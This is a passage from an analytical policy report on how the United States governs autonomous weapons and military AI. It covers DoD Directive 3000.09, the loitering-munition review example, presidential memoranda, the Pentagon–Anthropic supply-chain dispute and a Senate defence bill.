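- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only *materiel* (equipment, not people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again targeting only materiel;
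- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemption for crewed ships covers the Phalanx, a rapid-firing naval gun in service since 1980. Its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could track. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, new in 2023, is considerably looser. Scharre notes that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" could cover almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory. In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and could fight an enemy tank formation if it met one. The tanks would count as materiel even with crews inside.

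The 2023 version also allows a defensive weapon to be located away from the base it protects and supervised over a network. Breaking Defense warns that such a weapon could still fire after the network fails. This is doubtful under the directive's definition of operator-supervised weapons. If a weapon keeps firing after its supervisor loses the connection, nobody can stop it in time, so it arguably no longer meets the definition and should lose the exemption. The directive would be clearer if it stated this outright.

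Officials unsure whether a weapon needs review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. Its members represent the under secretaries, the general counsel, the CDAO, the test office and the Joint Staff, and all must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The group advises and has no vote, but its position is more secure than the Responsible AI council's because the under secretary for policy must appoint its chair and approve its charter.

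### A loitering munition in the flowchart

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into. One could, for example, search a ten-kilometre square for armoured vehicles, using a camera and image-recognition software, and dive on the first match. The Israeli Harpy attacks radars in a similar way. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) writes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that it can wait up to nine hours for emissions that match its library of enemy radars.

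A programme manager starts the flowchart by checking whether an earlier approval covers the munition, or whether the department intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Neither is true here. The launch crew chose an area and a type of vehicle, and a general type is not a "specific target group". None of the other exemptions in the flowchart fits a munition that carries explosives and searches for vehicles to attack. An abort button would make it operator-supervised, but the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defence. The munition therefore needs senior review. Before development, the three officials would have to verify, for instance, that it breaks off when it leaves the chosen area and that the design accounts for tractors and ambulances. If the reviewers refuse approval, the flowchart ends at "Do not develop or field the system."

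If the munition sends its video to an operator, who picks a particular vehicle before the munition dives, it is semi-autonomous. It exits the flowchart at the top box and goes through the ordinary buying process. Department guidance should require the programme to document this classification before development and again before fielding. The general rules on design, testing and legal review still apply, but the operator need not control the munition all the way to the target. Just Security describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 that could pursue a selected target after losing their data link.

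A munition needs the full review if it has an autonomous mode that troops are meant to use, even if an operator normally chooses the targets. It counts as semi-autonomous if its software could choose targets by itself but the department does not intend it to. The hardware and most of the software could be identical in both cases. The main safeguard is that combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or functional area, must not use or modify a weapon beyond its exemption without senior approval.

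The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that the weapons would not select and attack new targets on their own if communications failed. The 2023 version does not contain this requirement. A weapon intended to choose targets when its link fails would still need review as an autonomous weapon, but the 2012 rule also covered designs that would do so without anyone intending it.

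Finally, suppose reviewers approved the autonomous version for use against tanks and rocket launchers, and a software update adds supply trucks to its targets. A modified weapon needs new approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the reviewers approved. Many supply trucks look like civilian ones, so it would be hard to argue that this change is minor. Retraining the software on more pictures of the same tanks would probably need only further testing.

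The directive does not define "substantially". The service that owns the munition makes the initial judgment and can ask the working group for advice. In 2022, Allen had proposed a more practical approach, in which reviewers would approve the process for retraining and testing a model and specify in advance which new features would require another review. The 2023 version of the directive lists the kinds of change that matter but does not provide for approving a process.

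Adding trucks as targets for the operator-controlled version would not trigger senior review, because the munition would still be semi-autonomous. But an operator with a few seconds to decide may rely heavily on what the software highlights, and mistakenly striking a truck could be just as lethal.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on counter-drone requirements, said that existing policy did not give the military the authority "to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in any decision to use lethal force against a person, and that he thought this was well within current policies. Allen, who collected both statements for CSIS, notes that the directive allowed the uses Pelini ruled out and exempted them from senior review. The misunderstanding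 has continued since the directive was rewritten. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a Defense Department official cites the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the directive requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. By contrast, the United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use.

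The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon, but an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs either the reviewers' approval or a waiver from the deputy secretary. Autonomous weapons were already common when the directive appeared. According to Horowitz in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), around 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s.

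Horowitz's defence of human judgment depends on when someone exercises it. He imagines an air-to-air missile that, once launched, uses AI to find its target and cannot be recalled. As with today's radar-guided missiles, a commander has authorised force and a pilot has fired the missile, so Horowitz sees the same human responsibility despite the smarter seeker. A harder case, in his view, is an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to find and shoot down enemy bombers. He expects an autonomous tank to be harder still, because it would meet a much greater variety of circumstances and targets.

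This argument is persuasive for the missile, whose pilot knows roughly what is in front of it and how long it will fly. It becomes weaker as a weapon travels further and searches for longer, because the commander's decision rests on older information. If the mission is long enough, almost any attack would count as authorised by a human. How demanding the judgment requirement is depends heavily on the limits of time and area that reviewers insist on, and the public text leaves those limits to be decided case by case.

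### The directive's answers to the seven questions

| Question | Answer in the 2023 version |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | The whole department, with specific duties for named offices and commanders. Other agencies are outside it. |
| Which systems are covered? | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones. Cyber capabilities, mines and systems that are not weapons are among the exclusions. |
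| What must be shown about human control? | First, a design that allows appropriate human judgment; later, a demonstration that the weapon, controls and training allow it. There is no numerical threshold. |
| Who approves? | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, twice, for weapons that need senior review. |
| Who may waive or change the rule? | The deputy secretary may waive senior review for "urgent military need". The department's leadership can rewrite the directive. |
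| What is recorded and reported? | Programmes should document why a weapon is exempt. The text requires no public record of reviews or waivers. |
| What follows a breach? | The text sets no penalty, so ordinary discipline has to do the work. |

The directive's provisions on approval are far more precise than anything in the Responsible AI plan. The directive gives much less help to outsiders who want to know whether the officials did their job.

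### Waivers, the CIA and the wording

In a 2023 review written with a Harvard Law School clinic, Human Rights Watch objected that officials could waive the senior review. Any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may ask the deputy secretary for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review after the emergency.

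The 2012 version did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, so on paper the deputy secretary can now waive the legal checks within the senior review. The waiver does not cover the design requirement, the testing rules, or a separate paragraph that still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An urgently needed weapon should therefore still undergo legal review and testing, but without a joint decision by senior officials who can refuse it. Congress has since required notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation.

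Human Rights Watch also criticised the directive because it does not bind police and border agencies or the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has played an active role in armed drone operations. The Pentagon could not fix this by redrafting the directive, because a deputy secretary of defense cannot give the CIA orders. The criticism is better directed at the White House and Congress, and Human Rights Watch does recommend a national law or policy for the whole government. For now, an autonomous weapon that the CIA bought for itself would not need the Pentagon's senior review.

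Two of the group's objections to the wording are weaker. The first is that "shall" had become "will", which can suggest a prediction rather than a duty. An official replied that the department's style guide required the change, and the guide does prohibit "shall". The group also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covered only force against the wrong target and no longer covered unintended harm to nearby civilians, but the definition still expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

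The deletion of several references to "control" is more significant. The 2012 version referred to preventing "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which concerned hackers rather than commanders. Officials told Human Rights Watch that they had removed the word for technical accuracy and to keep the focus on judgment. The department replaced the phrase in some places with wording about interference by unauthorised parties and deleted it in others. The design rules still require protection against such interference, but the edits show how determined the department was to avoid a term that its diplomats had opposed for years at the United Nations.

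### How many reviews have there been?

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even attempted the review, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the process was. But the lack of attempts doesn't show how rigorous a review would have been. The exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted to field, the more ambitious weapons may still have been experiments, and some officers may have given up on projects that they wrongly thought were illegal. Pelini's remark is direct evidence of that mistaken belief.

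Officials stopped giving a clear answer in 2023. In January, civil society groups asked whether any weapon had been through the review. An official declined to comment on individual systems, although the question did not require naming one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a senior department expert said in August that the process had started but he did not know how much he could discuss because it was "not unclassified". A spokesperson again refused to comment in September.

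The directive sets out how officials approve offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but the approvals are secret, so the text cannot show whether the United States currently authorises any. Just Security nevertheless infers from it that the country does not, and adds that no reports suggest otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

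Without yearly figures for reviews, refusals and waivers, the public cannot tell whether the reviews are strict or approve everything. The department has good reasons to keep a particular weapon's targeting logic secret, but an enemy would probably gain little from yearly totals. A total of one may be an exception, because people could guess which programme it involved. In that case, the department could give the details to Congress in a classified report.

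### What "appropriate" leaves open

Human Rights Watch complains that the directive explains neither what an appropriate level of judgment is nor who decides. On the first point, the US government has said at the United Nations that the appropriate level varies with circumstances. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the government also said that the level can differ even between functions within one weapon.

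The directive handles the question of who decides better than its critics acknowledge. For weapons that need senior review, the three officials must verify at both stages that people can exercise appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the decision falls mostly to the service that wants the weapon and so has an interest in the outcome. Because reviewers do not publish their reasoning, outsiders cannot see whether past cases have given "appropriate" a settled meaning. The working group could keep an internal record of that reasoning, but its listed duties do not include this.

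The dispute over this word reflects a disagreement about bans. Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. The directive instead requires senior review of autonomous weapons that use force against people, and the deputy secretary can waive that review. Horowitz thinks it would be much harder to show that such a weapon works than one that attacks ships or aircraft, particularly if it had to judge who is a combatant, but he leaves that assessment to the reviewers. A ban on targeting people would be easier to check than a flexible standard, since testers can establish what a weapon is built to attack. But it would also rule out a future weapon that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than soldiers do. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much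 weight to give that possibility.

### The 2026 argument over definitions

The White House ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, which reopened the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, argued for a limited update with clearer boundaries for a "specific target group" and guidance on AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to adapt to new technology, and said he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared the department would move too fast to think through the consequences.

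CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes a bigger change. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", in a munition or in the software directing it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Bondar and Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, when the software that commands many drones may be what chooses the targets. That software can combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike.

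The problem is real, but the directive's existing text may already cover part of it. The glossary defines an operator as a *person*. If planning software assigns a truck to the loitering munition and no person chooses the truck, no operator has selected the target, so the munition is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon. It would need senior review unless another exemption applied. The gap is clearer when a program proposes the truck and a person approves it in two seconds. The munition then remains semi-autonomous, and a separate planning program may not count as a weapon system, which would put it outside the directive.

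Bondar and Mande's definition alone would not close that gap, because a person still intervenes. They also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the planning program, but it could also cover a lot of other software, from intelligence analysis to ammunition allocation. Three of the department's most senior officials could not review every update to all of it. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates specific targets for attack and require trials to show that operators reject its bad suggestions in the time they actually have.

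## United States: presidential memoranda and the dispute over supplier limits

A narrower rule of that kind would need only a senior official's signature, and a successor could repeal it the same way. Between October 2024 and June 2026, one president issued government-wide rules on AI in national security, the next rescinded them, and the defense secretary told his officials to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their products. Congress did not vote on any of these actions. The order about suppliers led to a legal dispute with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, over whether a supplier may forbid certain military uses of AI.

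### Memorandum 25 and its lists of uses

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database, describes the memorandum as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. These covered intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, so, unlike Directive 3000.09, they applied to the CIA.

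The framework sorted the riskier uses of AI into two lists. Agencies could not use AI for anything on the prohibited list, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorously testing the software and having trained, legally accountable staff oversee the estimates. Nor could they use AI in ways that removed the human role in nuclear decisions.

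The second list contained "high-impact" uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Agencies could pursue these uses but first had to assess the risks, test the system realistically, train its operators and arrange human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these requirements but had to give reasons in writing. Agencies also had to keep a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses.

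The rule on casualty estimates was probably the most useful for human control. Software that estimates casualties is decision support, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover, and a bad estimate can lead a commander to approve a strike that should have been rejected. The framework, which lasted about nineteen months, set no threshold for "rigorous" testing, and each agency largely judged its own compliance. But it named the official who could grant a waiver and required records, which is more than most AI strategies do.

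### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Despite the title, much of this memorandum from the Department of War (2026) consists of orders to named officials, many with deadlines:

- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which meant by 8 July.
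- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers for troops to receive the latest models within 30 days of public release.
- The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

The 2021 Responsible AI tenets also took the form of a memorandum. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, played down their force in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026): "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The January strategy has no higher legal rank, but the secretary wrote it, and its central orders name an official, a task and a date. In effect, the department drafted its orders to speed up adoption in more binding terms than its safeguards.

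Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He told the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions. These measures would not show whether an operator can catch a wrong target in time. Neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09 appears in the public text.

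That silence leaves it unclear whether the Barrier Removal Board can waive the directive's senior review. No statute requires the review, so on a literal reading the board could waive it, although the directive reserves that decision to the deputy secretary. Lawyers would probably argue that the specific rule on weapons prevails over a general power to remove barriers. However, the secretary outranks the deputy who approved the directive, and the under secretary who sets up the board also takes part in the senior review before development. An explicit exception for weapons reviews would have settled the question.

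The 30-day target could also conflict with the directive. Installing a newer model in a weapon may make the weapon "substantially differ" from the version that reviewers approved, and a month leaves little time for realistic trials. The target is much easier to defend for office software.

An "any lawful use" term removes a supplier's limits without replacing them. Federal law restricts domestic surveillance, but it does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets. Beyond the law, the remaining limits on commanders are the department's own policies, chiefly Directive 3000.09, and a use that violates a policy is not necessarily unlawful. Responsible AI had previously referred to restraint by the department itself. GAO notes that the strategy redefined it to mean using models free from usage constraints that may limit lawful military applications.

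### What NSPM-11 requires

President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and others with a national security role. Its policy rests on four pillars:

- *Adoption*: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.
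- *Adaptation*: agencies adapt commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where commercial products do not fit.
- *Assurance*: AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. No company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade a system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
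- *Accountability*: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting these obligations.

The assurance pillar comes closest to addressing human control. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition if engineers corrected its software the day after a mistaken strike. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a criticism of competitors who neglect it. The wording on control is mostly about keeping suppliers from interfering with the chain of command, with very little about an operator's power to stop a machine.

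The memorandum assigns the detailed work to others. These are the tasks most relevant to weapons:

| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | Secretary of defense |
| 3 September | Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Nobody named |
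| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing and validating AI | Secretary of defense; director of national intelligence |
| 3 October | Develop a joint strategy for AI risk management | The same two officials and the director of the National Security Agency |

NSPM-11 rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework with its two lists. The rescission took effect at once, but the policy meant to replace the framework was not due for 90 days. In the meantime, apparently nothing replaced the rule on casualty estimates, although the laws of war and the department's own procedures still applied. The public cannot check whether the classified annex contains limits on the use of force or exceptions to them.

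Agencies must also terminate contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. The most likely targets are suppliers that restrict military uses, but as written the clause also covers suppliers that help an agency with unauthorised surveillance. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Waivers for weapons under the 2023 directive have no such time limit.

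The last clause of NSPM-11 provides that the memorandum creates no right or benefit that any party can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. American presidents routinely end such documents this way. If an agency ignores the accountability pillar, a person under surveillance cannot sue for breach of the memorandum and must rely on a statute or constitutional right instead. This leaves enforcement of the memorandum to the president and those who report to him.

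Advocacy groups disagreed about NSPM-11. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco, in a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation titled *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated military policies and the effort to hire technical staff. The memorandum's effect depends largely on the documents it ordered, since its pillars are mostly declaratory.

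### The overdue directive

The deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the department appears not to have published a new version. It may have issued one without publishing it, but a delay seems more likely, because it published the 2012 and 2023 versions and the CDAO's charter was also late. NSPM-11 sets no penalty for missing the deadline and did not repeal the 2023 version, which stays in force until the department replaces it.

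The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The order does not require such a change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, which is compatible with either keeping or weakening the senior review. The order also does not require keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

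Senator Gallego's objections were mostly about military risk. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. An adversary who knew this would have a reason to manipulate such a weapon into causing an accident. Gallego requested answers within two weeks and, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, also asked whether the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His argument is a useful reply to the claim that safeguards only slow the military down, because losing an airfield would slow it much more.

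The change from a ten-year to a yearly review of the directive will have a lasting effect even if the first update changes little. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. But a weapon that takes four years to develop could be subject to four versions of the directive, with different requirements at its two senior reviews. Limiting the yearly changes to technical standards would reduce that problem.

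Military doctrine has apparently moved faster. According to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 on internal documents about revised US targeting doctrine that would give AI a larger role in selecting targets in future. The summary beneath the Russian headline does not support the headline's stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI. This evidence is thin and second-hand, but if it is accurate, the change matters because doctrine shapes how staffs use decision-support software, including programs outside Directive 3000.09, and the military can revise doctrine without a senior review of any weapon.

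Hegseth also announced a new headquarters for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command is meant to have powers like those of an armed service. Under the 2023 directive, the services certify training and conduct legal reviews, so the update will need to specify who does this for weapons that the new command develops or buys.

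### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

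On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk to the department's systems. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The exclusion also applies to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association called the measures against the company "unprecedented coercive actions".

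Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave most of the reasons. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

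### Two designations, two courts

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The first designation rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which has the narrower definition of supply-chain risk. A federal judge in northern California set it aside on 27 August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and described the measure as "unlawful retaliation".

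The second rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the Act, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that the Act covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

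Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. This is sound, but it applies equally to every company that retrains its models. Anthropic stood out because it had openly declared two limits and refused to drop them. The department could reasonably treat that as evidence of what a later version might refuse to do, while a critic could point out that a supplier with undisclosed limits would be more dangerous.

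The majority also rejected the company's other arguments. It held that the secretary could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor, and that the need for speed justified hearing the company only after excluding it. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because of the contract term, not the advocacy. The California judge had seen retaliation in the other designation. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that ruling, which applied the narrower definition.

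Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". That reading would exclude "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading is closer to the ordinary idea of sabotage, but the majority's better fits the concerns of an official worried about whether software will keep working, since a refusal in the middle of an operation does the same damage whatever the reason for it.

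By mid-October, the California victory had brought Anthropic limited practical relief because the broader exclusion was still in force. The company was considering its options, which could include seeking review by a larger panel of the same court or by the Supreme Court, according to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny. WIRED also said appeals in both cases could last for years.

### Elected government and the right to refuse

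The best argument for the government's position is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A company also sees little of the classified context in which officers make decisions. If a headquarters used four models with four usage policies, its staff would have to work out which supplier's rules applied to each task. A supplier that forbids autonomous weapons might also later forbid a lawful operation against a country where it hopes to do business. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) considers the central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

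That argument shows that the government should decide what its forces do, but it is a weaker defence of the term "any lawful use". The term came from one official's memorandum, without a vote in Congress, and sets no limit beyond existing law. The democratic case is much stronger for governing autonomous weapons by statute, with public debate, than by a directive that the government's own officials can rewrite or waive.

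Anthropic's supporters can argue that a company is free to decline business. An engineering firm that doubts its engine is safe in a helicopter may refuse to sell it for that use, and the army may buy another engine. AI developers have also tested their models more than most customers have, and may know of failures that a procurement officer would not think to look for. The department knew about Anthropic's restrictions, because they were already in the contract and it had to ask for a change to remove them. But a company's private judgment about safety can be mistaken or self-interested, and the public cannot appeal against it.

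The government may refuse to buy a model that comes with restrictions, and the supplier may also refuse to sell one without them. The disagreement is over what else the government may do if they cannot agree. Ending the contract alone would have left Anthropic free to supply other contractors on Pentagon work, which the exclusion prevents. If Claude would be a danger inside the department's information systems, removing it from contractors' systems also makes sense. But if the real objection was to the contract term, the wider exclusion looks like pressure on the company and is likely to discourage other suppliers from proposing limits.

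### Contracts as a source of human control

The advantage of a supplier's contract clause over a directive is that the department cannot change it alone. If the secretary removed the senior review, the contract would still forbid the use until the parties changed or ended it. The supplier can also train its model to refuse certain requests, which works even when the people using it have not read the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", however, such training may itself support an exclusion.

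In most other respects, such a clause is a poor substitute for an executive instrument. It binds only the parties and covers only systems that use that supplier's model. A prohibition on a category of use, such as Anthropic's, does not require anyone to show that an operator can stop an attack or to obtain an official's approval. The supplier can waive the limit by renegotiating, just as Anthropic loosened its other terms. After a breach, the supplier's main remedy is to withdraw its product, which is the risk the department cited for excluding Anthropic. Civilians harmed by a prohibited use would probably have no claim under the contract.

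Suppliers also have trouble finding out how the military uses their products. Much of the work is classified, and a developer may supply the troops through a contractor such as Palantir. In the Maduro episode, a question about use became part of the case against the company. Suppliers need to ask about use to enforce their terms, but asking may now make them appear unreliable.

Another difficulty is the scope of a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran. Neither such a ban nor Directive 3000.09 would prevent this as long as people approved the attacks, however little time they had for each. A company that wanted to prevent it would have to regulate how officers use its product, which is where the government's objection to private control is most persuasive.

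The government can avoid that objection by writing the safeguards into contracts itself. A contract for targeting software could require the supplier to provide results from trials in which operators had to reject bad suggestions, to report every retraining before the new version reaches troops, and to keep logs that investigators can read. None of these terms gives the company a veto over operations, and they fit the assurance pillar of NSPM-11, which already calls for testing and for government knowledge of any material change. Contracting officers are unlikely to add them to every contract on their own, because they cost money and take time. But in his January memorandum, Hegseth gave one under secretary 180 days to put a single phrase into every AI services contract, and a secretary could order clauses on human control in the same way.

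## United States: Congress and the move from directive to statute

A secretary who can require human-control clauses in contracts can also have them removed. A statute is harder to undo, because repeal normally takes a vote in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress mostly legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. Until now it has used these acts mainly to make the Pentagon report on its rules for autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would put many of those rules into law.

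### What the law already requires

The Congressional Research Service lists three duties tied to Directive 3000.09 or the weapons it governs:

- Under section 251 of the act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and must describe and explain it.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a "comprehensive report" each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
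- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of every waiver.

The committees should therefore know more than the public does. The department will not confirm publicly whether any weapon has passed the senior review, but it must report approvals to Congress every year. If it has issued the overdue update to the directive without announcing it publicly, it must tell the committees within 30 days.

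Under these duties, Congress learns of a change but cannot veto it. The duties also depend on the directive keeping roughly its present form. If a new version abolished the senior review, the department would have to explain the change once, but after that it would have no waivers to notify Congress about and no senior approvals to list in its yearly report. The department can also miss deadlines, as it did with its report on the reorganisation of its test office.

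### The Senate committee's text

The committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026 and voted 18 to 9 to send it to the full Senate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as the committee's first attempt to regulate in this area. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. It also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit Kelly with the provision on human authority over lethal force.

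The sponsors presented their bill as compatible with moving quickly on military AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, argues that competition with China and Russia "demands speed", which "must be matched with care". The original bill would have required human oversight and a manual override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

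The main provision in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) is section 1647. It opens with general duties that follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 almost one by one, except that "deliberate steps" to minimise bias have become deliberate steps to ensure accuracy. The more specific rules come next. "To the maximum extent practicable", autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities would have to:

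- let operators supervise the weapon during a mission;
- let commanders or operators intervene in an attack, or end it, at every stage;
- include fail-safes that give people manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system;
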